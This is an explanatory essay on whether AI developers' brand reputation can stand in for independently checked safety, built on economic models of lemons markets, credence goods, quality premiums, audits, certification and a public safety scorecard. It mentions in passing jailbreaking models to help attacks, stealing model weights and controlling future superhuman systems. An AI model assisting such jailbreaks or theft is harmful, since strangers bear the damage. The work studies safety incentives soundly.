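# Can brand reputation substitute for verifiable safety assurance in AI markets?

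## What does it mean for a good name to stand in for checked safety?

Brand reputation is what buyers, investors and others believe about a firm's quality from its past conduct. A trusted firm can sell more or charge more, and it stands to lose that income if people catch it supplying something worse than it promised. Verifiable safety assurance is evidence about safety that someone independent of the developer can check. AI markets have many famous brands but little of this evidence. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that most outside assessments of leading AI developers rest on public information and public products, which rarely reveal the exact conditions of a test or whether a developer softened bad results. Customers who cannot check a product's safety often rely on the developer's reputation instead.

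Suppose a hospital wants an AI model that summarises patient records and warns staff when a patient is getting worse. One offer comes from a famous developer whose safety work no outsider has examined. The other comes from a developer the hospital's board has never heard of and includes a report by an independent auditor.

The board can infer from the famous name that gross and frequent failures would probably have become news, since many customers already use the model, and that the developer has a great deal of future business to lose. But the board can't learn from the name how well the developer guards the model against theft, or how the model behaves in one-in-a-million situations. From the audit report, the board learns what somebody with access found when they examined certain claims on a certain date. It learns nothing about matters outside the audit's scope, and AI systems change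 so often that, according to Brundage and colleagues, an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. The unknown developer also has little reputation to protect after the audit ends.

A hospital can't tell from a vendor's name or an audit report how a model will perform on its own patients. *Moving beyond the benchmarks*, a paper on evaluating AI in health care, gives the example of a model from the American health-software company Epic that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In an outside validation, the model had an AUROC of 0.63, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. This was far below its advertised performance. Epic's reputation had not prevented the gap, and an audit that used another hospital's patients might have missed it. Hospitals can check for such gaps themselves, but of 2,425 US hospitals that use predictive models,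 only 61% evaluate accuracy locally and 44% assess bias.

### How good sellers leave a market

When buyers cannot tell good products from bad, good sellers are hurt too. *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) shows why, using the example of used cars ("lemon" is American slang for a bad one). Owners know how good their cars are and buyers do not, so good and bad cars sell at the same price.

In his numerical model, restated here in dollars instead of abstract units, cars vary evenly in quality, from one worth nothing to its owner to one worth $2,000. Buyers value each car at one and a half times what its owner does, so every car ought to be sold. But buyers cannot see quality, so they will pay only what the average car on offer is worth to them. With all the cars on offer, the average car is worth $1,000 to its owner and $1,500 to a buyer. At a price of $1,500, owners of the best quarter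 of the cars keep them. The remaining cars are worth $750 on average to their owners, so buyers now pay at most $1,125, and owners of the next-best cars withdraw. The average value to owners then falls to about $563 and the price to about $844. Each round cuts the price by another quarter, until no cars are left to trade. In general, at any price *p*, the cars on offer are worth *p*/2 on average to their owners and therefore 3*p*/4 to buyers, which is always less than *p*.

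Akerlof's argument about cars also applies to AI developers, with one difference. A car's quality is already set when it reaches the market, but a developer keeps choosing how careful to be. Careful developers are therefore more likely to stop being careful than to go out of business. Akerlof noted that sellers have an incentive to lower quality when buyers judge by an average, because the reward for good quality goes mainly to the whole group of sellers. Brundage and colleagues see the same danger in frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems, because responsible developers bear higher safety costs while less cautious ones can make similar claims more cheaply. *When Life Gives You AI* (2026) simulates such a market with AI systems as the goods.

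The fact that AI sells is weak evidence that the problem is small. In Akerlof's used-car model, trade collapses because buyers value the cars at only 1.5 times what sellers do. If buyers valued them at more than twice what sellers do, every car would sell at a single price, even though buyers still couldn't tell good cars from bad ones. A product can be useful enough to support a booming market in which nobody earns extra for safety.

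Akerlof also listed institutions that keep such markets working. Guarantees move the risk to the seller, and licences certify skill. Brand names indicate quality and give customers a "means of retaliation", since disappointed customers buy less next time. He observed that chain restaurants in the United States cluster along highways between cities, where customers are seldom local and cannot know which restaurants are good. Whether the threat of lost sales keeps a seller honest depends first on whether customers ever find out that the quality was poor, and then on how much future business the seller stands to lose.

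### What buyers can find out, and when

Economists sort goods by when a buyer can judge their quality. Phillip Nelson separated search goods from experience goods in 1970, and Darby and Karni added credence goods in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973). A buyer can judge a search good, such as clothing, by inspecting it before paying, and an experience good, such as wine, by consuming it. A buyer may be unable to judge a credence good even after using it.

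Economists use "credence good" in two senses, according to Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter's *The Economics of Credence Goods* (2011). In the first, the customer can observe the result but does not know what was needed to achieve it, as when a car runs after a repair and the owner cannot tell whether it needed all those new parts. In the second, the customer knows what he wants but cannot observe whether he got it, as with tuna that is supposed to have been caught without harming dolphins. AI safety is mostly a credence good in the second sense.

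A brand's ability to assure customers depends on whether they can tell when the company cuts corners. Jotwell (2010), an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, uses Kodak as an example. If Kodak skimped on paper quality, customers would notice and complain online, and that prospect is enough to deter it. If it quietly gave up a green manufacturing process, its cameras might work exactly as before, and customers would keep paying extra for a benefit that no longer existed.

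Brundage and colleagues group the risks that an auditor of AI developers should cover into misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and wider social effects such as addiction. A customer in ordinary use can observe very different amounts of each:

| Safety property | What a customer notices in normal use | Kind of good | Who mostly bears the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday errors, such as a wrong date in a patient summary | Many of them, fairly soon | Experience | The customer and the people it serves |
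| Resistance to misuse, such as refusing to help with a cyberattack | Almost nothing, since honest customers never ask | Credence | Strangers |
| Security of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy | Nothing | Credence | Strangers and the developer |
| Rare dangerous behaviour | Nothing until it happens | Credence, for any single customer | Anyone |
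| Gradual effects, such as dependence on the system | Little, because the change is slow | Mostly credence | Users |

*The Graded Kilobyte* (Sarantinos, 2026) argues that even ordinary AI output is largely a credence good, because a buyer often cannot tell subtly wrong code from correct code. Sarantinos works for a vendor in this market, so the paper is more useful as an argument than as evidence. It still draws a useful distinction between poor quality, which surfaces eventually, and a safety failure, which "may never".

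If a model does something dangerous once in a million uses, a hospital that uses it 50,000 times a year has about a one in twenty chance of seeing the failure that year. A developer that serves a hundred million uses a day would encounter it about a hundred times daily. The developer has this information, but it affects the developer's reputation only if somebody gathers the scattered cases and publishes them.

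For some of these properties, better information would not be enough. Someone who steals a model or jailbreaks it to help with an attack will usually harm people who never bought anything from the developer, which economists call an externality. Even a perfectly informed hospital might decline to pay to protect strangers, and the risk of losing its business would then give the developer no reason to protect them. Brundage's *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment* therefore bases its standard on danger to third parties. Outsiders should have high confidence that a developer will not cause a catastrophe by accident, enable others to cause one, or guard its technology so loosely that thieves could cause one.

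An AI error can also damage the reputation of a firm other than the developer. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a developer that supplies several competing businesses, such as travel agencies with chatbots. When a chatbot gives bad legal advice, the agency's reputation suffers. The developer is affected only through the fees it can negotiate, and it may invest too little in safety because those fees do not capture the full benefit. The model covers only lower-impact errors and explicitly excludes catastrophic risks, so market incentives for the developer can fall short even where they should work best.

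### Reputation, audit, certification and liability

A developer's reputation suffers after people learn of a failure, which may be long after the harm or never. Before the harm, reputation influences the developer only because the developer expects that damage. Buyers and investors base their opinion of the developer on whatever they happen to learn from their own use, the press and the developer's statements.

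A third-party audit can take place before any harm occurs, and it uses information that the public lacks. Brundage and colleagues say the auditor's role is to verify whether a developer's safety claims are true and to evaluate the developer's systems and practices against relevant standards. In *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI*, Avin, Belfield and colleagues (2021) say an auditor with access to restricted material can either vouch for the developer's claims or release the information in anonymous or aggregated form. They add that audits build trust only if people trust the auditors and failing an audit has real consequences.

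Certification is a published statement by a third party that a product or firm meets a standard. *AI Governance through Markets* (2025) notes that it often follows an audit. The certificate reduces the auditor's findings to something a buyer can read before signing. To the extent that the buyer trusts the certifier, a credence quality becomes almost a search quality. This is clearly useful to lesser-known firms. Pennic (2026), in *URAC Awards First Health Care Artificial Intelligence Accreditations*, reported that the accreditation body URAC gave its first health care AI accreditations to Guidehealth, RediMinds and SandsRx, none of which is widely known. Buyers still need to check whom a certificate covers. Hughes (2026), in *Hackensack Meridian Health first to earn Joint Commission's responsible health AI certification*, reported that the first holder of that certificate is a hospital system,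 not a developer.

Liability is the legal duty to pay for harm one has caused. Like reputation, it penalizes a developer after harm occurs, and the prospect of that penalty deters harm. But a court can compel the developer to hand over documents that customers would not see. Unlike a brand, liability also gives a claim to injured people who were never customers.

Dulleck and colleagues compared some of these forces in a laboratory market with 936 participants. Sellers knew which of two qualities a buyer needed, and buyers did not. The researchers switched liability, verifiability, reputation and competition on and off in every combination. Liability, meaning that the seller had to supply a quality good enough for the buyer's need, made a crucial difference to how well the market worked, while reputation had little effect. They cite earlier experiments on experience goods in which reputation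 did improve the outcome. This contrast fits the argument about Kodak's paper and its factories.

This result needs to be read with caution, though, because reputation in the experiment meant only that buyers could recognise sellers they had dealt with before. There was no press or word of mouth. Verifiability had at best a minor effect, but it meant only that buyers could see which quality they had received, not whether they needed it, which is much less than an audit provides. The goods were also like car repairs, where a buyer who gets an inadequate repair at least discovers that the problem remains.

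### From principles to verifiable claims

AI developers have long offered published promises as well as their reputations. By 2019 more than 80 organisations had adopted statements of AI ethics principles. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), a report by Miles Brundage and 58 co-authors, explained why such statements could not earn trust by themselves. Principles are not binding, it is often unclear what action they require, and outsiders are poorly placed to judge whether a developer follows them. The report made a comparison with air travel, where passengers trust an aircraft manufacturer because of the technologies, norms, laws and institutions around it rather than its publicity about safety. It acknowledged in a footnote that recent crashes had shown even these safeguards to be imperfect.

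As a remedy, the report proposed that developers make verifiable claims, which it defined as "falsifiable statements for which evidence and arguments can be brought to bear". "We take security seriously" is too vague to qualify, but "Nobody outside a team of twelve can copy the model's weights" does, although only a person with access to the developer's systems could test it. For this reason, the report recommended research into third-party auditing. It also recommended rewards for outsiders who find safety flaws and wider sharing of AI incidents, in which a system causes harm or comes close to it. According to the report, verification also benefits developers, because a company that can confirm that its competitors follow good practice feels less pressure to cut corners.

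### The test for substitution

Reputation substitutes for verifiable assurance only if it makes developers take the same care without anyone checking. Care means actions such as spending on testing and security, or holding back a release that the developer's own staff think unsafe. A fall in the share price may lead to care but doesn't count as care, because a developer that fears for its reputation can respond either by preventing failures or by keeping quiet about them. Avin and colleagues observed that fear of reputational harm discourages developers from sharing incidents in their own systems, especially when they cannot trust competitors to do the same.

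The words "without anyone checking" exclude some evidence that seems to favour reputation. If an independent laboratory finds a flaw in a famous model, newspapers report it and the developer repairs it, then concern for the brand helped prompt the repair, but only after a check supplied the information. Any care that developers take solely because of what customers notice in ordinary use can be credited to reputation.

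Reputation also has to be compared with checks that people can carry out. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* acknowledged that some important claims cannot be verified, and that verification would not ensure responsible development without institutions to align developers' incentives with the public interest. If no auditor can yet establish some property of a model, failing to guarantee that property does not by itself rule out reputation as a substitute.

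Two weaker claims are easy to mistake for the claim that reputation can replace checks. The first is that reputation helps a little, because a developer with a name to lose takes somewhat more care. This could be true even if reputation did almost nothing to prevent theft and misuse. The second is that reputation helps when combined with checks, because a bad audit harms a firm more if buyers had trusted it. *Trust or Check?* (2026) gives this some support, using a model in which users and developers adapt to each other over time. In the model, developers tend to provide safe systems when monitoring is fairly cheap and unsafe behaviour brings meaningful punishment. But the model treats all developers as alike and represents regulators only by the size of the punishment, so it doesn't show whether losing customers could ever be punishment enough on its own. If the second claim is right, the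 hospital should ask the famous developer for an audit before it signs.

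## When does fear of losing its reputation keep a seller careful?

A seller that cuts corners saves money now but risks losing customers later. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, worked out when the risk outweighs the saving. They assumed conditions very favourable to reputation. Buyers share what they learn at no cost, so if a firm cheats one customer, every customer knows by the next period and nobody buys its supposedly high-quality product again. The firm can't return under a new name. No court enforces promises and managers care only about money, so only the threat of lost sales could keep a firm honest.

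Even under these conditions, firms cheat if competition has pushed the price down to the cost of making a good product. An honest firm then earns only a normal return, so it loses nothing when customers leave. A dishonest firm can make a one-off profit by selling a low-quality product at the good product's price. Buyers foresee this and refuse to pay for quality, so nobody supplies it. Firms supply high quality only if the price exceeds its cost by enough that continuing to earn the margin is worth more than the one-off gain. Klein and Leffler compare this margin, the quality premium, to "protection money" that consumers pay so that firms keep their promises.

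The premium also repays what a firm spent on building its reputation, according to Shapiro's *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations* (1983). A new firm has to sell a good product at the price of a bad one until buyers learn its quality, and it accepts that loss only because the premium comes later. A careful but unknown AI developer is in the same position, so it needs investors who are willing to wait.

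### The smallest premium that works

Let *m* be the quality premium, the profit the firm earns each period from customers' trust while it supplies what it promised. Let *s* be what the firm saves each period by cutting corners, and *q* the chance each period that customers find out. The discount factor *d* is the value today of a dollar that arrives next period, so if *d* = 0.9, that dollar is worth 90 cents now. Assume that the firm loses all its sales once customers find out.

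A firm that is always careful earns *m* every period. The value today of those earnings is *m* + *dm* + *d*²*m* + …, or *m*/(1 − *d*).

A firm that always cuts corners earns *m* + *s* this period. With probability 1 − *q* nobody finds out, and the firm is in the same position next period. If *V* is the value of this strategy, then *V* = *m* + *s* + *d*(1 − *q*)*V*, which gives *V* = (*m* + *s*)/(1 − *d* + *dq*).

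Care is the better choice if *m*/(1 − *d*) is at least as large as *V*. Multiplying out and cancelling the terms common to both sides leaves *dqm* ≥ *s*(1 − *d*), so the condition is

*m* ≥ *s*(1 − *d*) / (*dq*).

Suppose a firm could save $10 million a year by cutting corners, and *d* is 0.9. If discovery is certain, the firm needs a premium of about $1.1 million a year to stay careful. If the chance of discovery is 5% a year, it needs about $22 million a year, more than twice what it would save.

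For a firm whose premium is $5 million a year, staying careful is worth $50 million. If customers were certain to find out, cutting corners would bring in $15 million once and nothing afterwards, so the firm would stay careful. With a 5% chance of discovery each year, cutting corners is worth about $103 million, because the firm collects the $15 million every year until someone notices, which takes twenty years on average.

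*Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation* (Shapiro, 1980), an earlier version of the theory, obtains the same relationship with more forgiving buyers. They keep buying from a firm that cheats, but they expect the quality it supplied last time and pay accordingly. The required premium is the interest rate multiplied by what the firm saves by cheating. If buyers observe quality only some of the time, that figure is divided by the probability that they observe it. (A discount factor of 0.9 corresponds to an interest rate of about 11%.) Shapiro gives a product's safety features as an example of something buyers struggle to detect even after purchase.

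### Late, rare and misleading discoveries

Delay weakens reputation even when customers are certain to discover corner-cutting eventually. If discovery takes ten years, the firm in the example needs a premium of about $19 million, almost as much as with a 5% yearly chance of discovery. Shapiro (1982), in *Consumer Information, Product Quality, and Seller Reputation*, concluded more generally that reputation can work only imperfectly because it rewards quality with a lag. If sellers choose their quality once and for all and buyers correctly anticipate it, that quality is still lower than fully informed buyers would get.

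The simple formula also overstates the effect of reputation by assuming that only careless firms suffer scandals. AI models sometimes fail even when their developers have been careful, and outsiders may not be able to tell bad luck from neglect. Suppose a careless firm has a 5% chance each year of losing its customers, and a careful one has a 2% chance. Care now reduces the risk by only three percentage points, and the careful firm is also less sure of keeping its customers. The required premium rises from $22 million to about $44 million.

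Customers may also forgive the firm. If exposure permanently costs it only a fifth of its premium, the premium has to be five times as large, or about $111 million, to have the same effect. The case for reputation therefore depends heavily on how many customers leave, which is an empirical question.

Reputation can also be an expensive way to buy safety. In this example, with a 5% chance of discovery, customers pay a premium of $22 million a year on top of the $10 million cost of the precautions. An independent check that raised the chance of discovery to 50% would cut the required premium to $2.2 million, so it would be worth having at any price up to about $20 million a year.

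Klein and Leffler treated brands and outside enforcement as alternatives, with the choice depending on cost. They wrote that a contract with legally enforceable penalties may be cheaper if a third party can specify and measure quality cheaply, and that government standards may be cheaper if contracts are expensive to write and cheating is very profitable. Shapiro's work suggests that brands and outside enforcement can also support each other, because a minimum standard limits how far a firm can lower quality and so how much it can save. In the example, a standard that halved the saving to $5 million would also halve the premium needed, from $22 million to $11 million.

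### What competition does to the premium

In Klein and Leffler's model, the premium survives even though high margins attract rivals, because buyers know how large it must be and take a lower price as a sign of poor quality. Rivals instead compete by spending money they couldn't recover if customers left, for example on logos, luxurious shops and celebrity endorsements. This spending uses up the excess profit a new firm could expect, but leaves the margin on each later sale intact. It also serves as collateral, and a customer who sees an expensive advertisement can infer that the firm expects to be in business for a long time.

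This requires a lot of AI customers, who would need at least a rough idea of what safety work costs and how much a developer must earn for that work to be in its own interest. Customers who don't know this may see a low price as a bargain. Competition then erodes the premium, and a developer that needs $22 million to stay careful but earns only $15 million will do better by cutting corners.

Klein and Leffler also noted that brands are unlikely to assure quality if a cheating firm can expand its output greatly at little extra cost, because the firm will want to sell as much as possible before customers find out. Their extreme case is money, which costs almost nothing to print and which governments therefore usually supply. Like other software, an AI model costs almost nothing to copy, but serving more customers takes computing power, which limits how quickly a developer can expand.

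*AI as a Credence Good* (Zhang, Li and Bao, 2026) models an AI market in which customers reward the wrong things. Two providers each choose between an ordinary model and a more reliable one that costs more to develop and run and responds more slowly. A provider that chooses the reliable model can buy a certificate that truthfully reports the model's quality, but only some users understand certificates, while all of them notice price and speed.

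The result can be a "quality trap", in which both providers offer the ordinary model although society would be better off if one offered the reliable model. Suppose, as an invented example, that greater reliability is worth $10 to each user, the slower response costs the user $2, and the provider pays $3 more per user to run the model. Apart from development costs, society gains $5 for each user who switches. But if only 40% of users understand the certificate, the average user sees a benefit of $4, or $2 after subtracting the cost of waiting. This is less than the extra $3 it costs to run the model. Unless better certificates could raise that 40% substantially, neither provider would offer the reliable model even if developing it were free.

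The model may exaggerate the problem in markets where informed buyers are easy to identify. It assumes that demand depends on the average perception of all users, so the provider can't sell the reliable AI model only to those who understand the certificate. In the example, those users see a net benefit of $8, well above the extra running cost. A developer that could sell to them separately, perhaps because they are banks or hospital groups with their own technical staff, might make a profit.

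The model also has only one round of sales, which rules out reputation. Zhang and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that repeated use teaches people little if they can't tell whether an answer was right. That is reasonable for subtle errors, but much less so for errors that users notice within a week. The model therefore describes the trap that arises where reputation fails to form, but it can't be used to estimate how common such cases are.

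In Tsoy's model of a developer that supplies several competing businesses, competition can raise or lower the businesses' investment in safety. A business with a safer chatbot has fewer costly accidents and can take sales from its rivals, so competing businesses generally invest more in safety than would maximise their industry's total profit. But competition also reduces the profit that each business has to protect. As the businesses' products become more alike, their safety investment first falls and then rises.

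The developer's incentives differ from those of its customers. One investment in the underlying model makes all of their chatbots safer, so the developer's return grows with the number of businesses it supplies. The businesses might all gain by jointly paying for a safer model, but they can't arrange this in separate fee negotiations.

Tsoy assumes that there is one developer, that businesses are identical, and that accidents become rarer in a predictable way as safety training data increases. Tsoy finds that businesses invest more than the industry optimum, but they may still invest too little, because the main welfare comparison leaves out the harm that accidents do to consumers. Tsoy also assumes that accidents damage only the businesses' reputations, which fits a developer whose model runs unnoticed inside another company's product better than a famous developer whose name would be in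 the headlines.

### Races and short horizons

A firm that thinks it may not survive has less reason to protect its reputation. Suppose the firm in the example believes there is a 20% chance each year that a rival will make its products worthless, however carefully it behaves. A dollar of next year's profit is then worth 72 cents to the firm instead of 90, because it may not be there to earn that dollar. With a 5% chance of discovery, the premium it needs rises from $22 million to $78 million.

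The table shows the yearly premium, in millions of dollars, that a firm needs in order to resist a saving of $10 million a year.

| Value today of a dollar next year | Discovery certain | 50% chance a year | 5% chance a year | 1% chance a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.95 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 10.5 | 53 |
| $0.90 | 1.1 | 2.2 | 22 | 111 |
| $0.72 | 3.9 | 7.8 | 78 | 389 |
| $0.50 | 10 | 20 | 200 | 1,000 |

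A race can also increase the gain from skimping on safety. Skipping a month of testing saves the cost of the tests and may bring a product to market before a rival's. If an early release helps win customers who stay for years, *s* could be far larger than the testing budget. And if a developer expects to become so dominant that customers have nowhere else to go, it may give less weight to the risk that they will leave.

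Klein and Leffler considered the case in which everyone knows when a firm will stop trading. In its last period the firm has no future sales to lose, so it cheats, and buyers who expect this pay only for low quality. The period before then becomes the last one that matters, so the firm cheats in that one too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier period, so no price premium is large enough to prevent cheating. But if buyers know only that the firm will close at some uncertain time, a premium can still keep it honest. The same presumably holds for an AI race whose end nobody can date, although a premium deters cheating less as the end seems to get closer.

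### Long records and shared names

In the repeat-purchase model, one lapse is enough to ruin a firm, but Bengt Holmström's career-concerns model suggests that a long record of success may protect a firm from the consequences of a lapse. In Holmström's model, nobody knows a manager's ability at first, including the manager. Employers judge ability from results, which also depend on effort and luck, and pay the manager according to their current opinion. Early results change that opinion more than later ones do, so the manager works hard at first and less hard over time.

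Suppose the employers' initial opinion has the same weight as one year's results. The latest year's results make up half of their opinion after the first year, but only a twentieth after nineteen years. If ability never changes, the manager's effort eventually fades. If ability does change, old results become less informative and managers have to keep proving their ability. Heinsalu (2018), in *Corrigendum to “Managerial Incentive Problems”*, corrected mathematical errors in Holmström's analysis but found that its conclusions stay qualitatively the same.

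An AI developer with a long and apparently clean record might similarly take less care, since customers would put an occasional failure down to bad luck. But it may not be able to do so for long, because each new model differs from the last and staff come and go, which makes past success weaker evidence about the current product. Holmström's model also deals with ordinary variation in results, whereas one disaster could change customers' opinion far more than an ordinary bad year would. The incentive to take less care is probably strongest where lapses would be minor and easy for customers to excuse.

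Developers also share a reputation as an industry. Tirole (1996), in *A Theory of Collective Reputations*, models a group's reputation as the aggregate of its members' individual reputations. Outsiders see each member's record only imperfectly, so they judge a member partly by how the group has behaved. In an earlier version of the paper, Tirole (1993) noted that members would have no incentive to protect the group's reputation if outsiders could see nothing of what each member did.

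Suppose ten equally large developers sell products that customers can't tell apart. If one cuts corners and the resulting scandal costs the industry $100 million, that developer loses only $10 million. It will therefore take too little care, even though the industry has a strong interest in safety. In practice, customers usually know which developer made a model, so the one at fault bears more than a tenth of the loss. But it still has no reason to consider its competitors' losses. Volkswagen's diesel scandal, for example, hurt other German carmakers.

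A damaged group reputation can also be very hard to repair. In Tirole's 1993 model, some members are always honest, some never are, and the rest are honest only when it pays. If cheating becomes so profitable for one period that all the members of this third type cheat, outsiders become suspicious of every member, including newcomers with no record. Because newcomers face suspicion whatever they do, honesty earns them little, so those of the third type cheat too, which confirms the suspicion. Under some conditions the group never recovers, even long after the original offenders have left, and a one-period crackdown has no lasting effect. The 1996 version also derives the conditions under which a group can rebuild its reputation.

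Tirole applied the same theory to people within a firm. A car buyer doesn't know which engineer or worker caused a defect, and so can't punish them. The firm has to find out who did poor work and dismiss them. If it can't see what individuals do, its employees have no reason to protect its name. Senior managers at an AI developer may care about its brand, but they will struggle to make their teams careful if they can't tell which one skipped a safety test. Reputation may therefore replace outside checks only in firms that have good internal checks.

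### Losses to the firm and losses to everyone else

When a firm loses customers after a disaster, its loss may be much smaller than the harm the disaster did. In an invented example, a developer worth $500 billion can reduce the chance of a disaster by one percentage point by spending more on safety. The disaster would do $1 trillion of harm and cost the developer 5% of its value, or $25 billion.

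The lower risk is worth $250 million to the developer (1% of $25 billion) and $10 billion to society (1% of $1 trillion). If the safety work costs $1 billion, a developer that considers only its reputation will not do it, although society would gain $9 billion after costs.

Better information about the developer would not close this gap, because in the example everyone already learns who was responsible. Angrier customers would not close it either. A firm can't lose more than it is worth, so even if every customer left and the developer became worthless, avoiding the risk would be worth only $5 billion to it, half of the benefit to society. Limited assets similarly cap what a firm can pay in legal damages.

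Reputation can also make a developer too careful. Suppose a chatbot says something embarrassing that does $10 million of harm, but the publicity reduces the developer's value by 1%, or $5 billion. The developer would then have reason to spend far more on preventing such remarks than they cost everyone else. It could put its safety budget into problems that attract headlines and neglect more dangerous ones that don't.

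### Where reputation should work best

Some firms can easily meet the condition on the premium. Suppose a developer earns a premium of $100 million a year, could save $10 million by cutting corners, and values next year's dollar at 95 cents. It will stay careful if the chance of discovery is just over 0.5% a year. Because such a small chance is enough, the firm's customers don't need to be well informed.

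Several features of the AI industry could put large developers in this position. Klein and Leffler expected brands to work better when customers buy often, and many AI customers renew subscriptions or pay for use continuously. Growth helps too, because a growing firm has more future sales to lose. In the first example, with a 5% chance of discovery, a premium that grows by 5% a year can start at about $12 million instead of $22 million. A developer that loses money now can also have a strong incentive to be careful, because the incentive depends on the profit it expects to earn later.

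High fixed costs may strengthen this incentive, and training a leading AI model requires a very large investment before the first sale. Rogerson (1983), in *Reputation and Product Quality*, found that higher fixed costs can lead to higher quality, even when customers judge quality imperfectly after use. This is probably because firms with high fixed costs need a larger margin on each sale to survive, so they lose more when a customer leaves. Rogerson also found that high-quality firms end up with more customers, because fewer leave dissatisfied and word of mouth brings in new ones.

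A company with many products has more to lose if one failure leads customers to avoid them all. Klein and Leffler thought this lets diversified firms assure quality at a lower premium on each product. Rasmusen (2012) concluded more narrowly that a firm can extend its reputation from one product to another only if it has a monopoly on at least one of them. On this view, a technology company that dominates another market could support its AI products with its existing name more easily than a company that sells only AI.

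Fear of losing its reputation should keep a developer more careful when it sells to businesses than when it sells to individual consumers. A bank or a hospital group buys in large volumes and renews its contract regularly, so losing such a customer is expensive for the developer. These customers also have the resources to test a model on their own data, and their staff talk to colleagues elsewhere who use the same one. But a business that has built its systems around one model may find it hard to leave, in which case exposure costs the developer much less than the formula assumes.

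There is good reason to expect developers to take care, without any outside check, over failures that these customers notice and suffer themselves, such as wrong dates in patient summaries. There is no such reason to expect them to guard model weights properly. If the chance of exposure were below half a percent a year, even a premium ten times the saving would not be enough to make a developer do so.

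## Can buyers tell which AI developers are safer?

How much a developer fears exposure depends on what buyers can find out about it. Buyers can use its products, read its documents, look up a public scorecard or follow the news. Many now also ask a chatbot, which may be made by the developer they are asking about.

### Learning from use

*When Life Gives You AI* reports an experiment on how well people learn about AI systems by using them. Each of 330 participants made ten decisions in each of three tasks: whether a skin image showed cancer, whether to approve a loan, and whether a hotel review was genuine. They could make each decision themselves or delegate it to one of ten simulated AI systems. People usually get 50–60% of such decisions right. The good systems were right 90% of the time and the bad ones, the "lemons", 15%. After each decision, participants learned immediately whether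 the answer was correct, and they earned 30 coins if it was.

The researchers varied the number of lemons among the ten systems (three, six or nine) and what participants could see. Some saw only the systems' names. Others also saw an accuracy score, which helped only partly because a third of the lemons had a high score too. A benchmark group of 30 people, facing nine lemons, also saw the quality of each system's training data, so they could identify the one good system with certainty.

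The table's accuracy figures are the values the design implies for a random choice. Its delegation rates combine the groups with and without scores.

| Lemons among ten systems | Accuracy of a random pick | Accuracy of a random pick among high scorers | Decisions delegated | Extra coins per ten decisions from seeing scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 68% | 81% | 60% | 36 |
| 6 | 45% | 65% | 48% | 24 |
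| 9 | 23% | 34% | 33% | 8 (not statistically significant) |

A typical participant without scores should have delegated everything when there were three lemons and nothing when there were six or nine. Participants did delegate less when there were more lemons, but the change was much too small. They overestimated the number of lemons when there were few and underestimated it when there were many, and thirty rounds of feedback barely improved their guesses.

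Seeing the scores helped people choose better systems when they delegated, but did not make them delegate more often. The better choices added about one correct answer in ten when lemons were rare. The benchmark group got about three more answers in ten right than people who faced nine lemons and saw only names. Yet even these fully informed participants delegated only 58% of their decisions to a system that was right 90% of the time. This cost them an average of 147 coins, nearly a fifth of what they would have earned by always delegating. The researchers suggest that participants may have been overconfident, wanted to stay in control or still distrusted AI. A developer that proves its quality may therefore still win less business than its product deserves.

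The experiment is better evidence about disclosure than about brands, because the researchers replaced all ten systems after every decision, so none could build a reputation. Brands would probably have worked very well in this market if the systems had kept their names. Participants could have spotted the lemons quickly, since a good system gets three answers in a row right 73% of the time and a lemon about 0.3% of the time.

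But they would have worked because quality meant accuracy, which participants could check immediately. When failures are one in a million, a hospital might not be able to tell, even after decades of use, that one model is three times as dangerous as another.

### What developers publish

In theory, voluntary disclosure could solve the problem, but only if developers can prove how safe they are. If they can do so at no cost, the safest developer will publish its proof. Buyers then think less of those that stay silent, so the next-safest publishes too, and eventually only the least safe has any reason to keep quiet. Economists call this unraveling. According to *When Life Gives You AI*, unraveling is often incomplete in practice because sellers publish selectively, bury bad news or make the information needlessly complicated.

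Much of what AI developers publish about safety is hard to check or easy to change. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a scorecard from a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, covers nine companies. Five have published safety frameworks, which set out the dangers the company looks for and how it will respond. But the index's reviewers found that the thresholds in these frameworks are rarely quantitative, so outsiders can't tell what evidence would trigger stronger safeguards.

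The reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned earlier pledges to pause on their own if their models approached certain danger levels. Anthropic, for example, now promises only to consider a pause, depending on what its competitors do. A customer who chose Anthropic for its original pledge has no obvious remedy, because the pledge was a public statement, not a term of the customer's contract.

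### A public scorecard

The index saves buyers from reading all these documents themselves. For the Summer 2026 edition, the institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June from public material and a questionnaire that five companies answered. The evidence covered 37 indicators, including tests for dangerous capabilities, protection for whistleblowers and performance on safety benchmarks. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six areas against absolute standards. Each expert graded only the areas they specialise in and decided how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged the grades.

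| Company | Overall grade | Score (out of 4.3) | Current harms | Existential safety | Answered the questionnaire |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B- | D+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C | D+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | D | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D- | F | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | C- | F | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | C- | F | No |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | F | F | No |
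| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | D- | F | No |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F | No |

"Existential safety" means readiness to control future systems that could match or exceed human abilities. It was the weakest area across the industry.

The five companies that answered the questionnaire took the top five places. Unraveling would predict this result if safer companies have less to hide. But the scoring method could also explain it, because answering the questionnaire is itself one of the 37 indicators and the answers give reviewers more to reward. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it struggles to distinguish poor transparency from poor practice.

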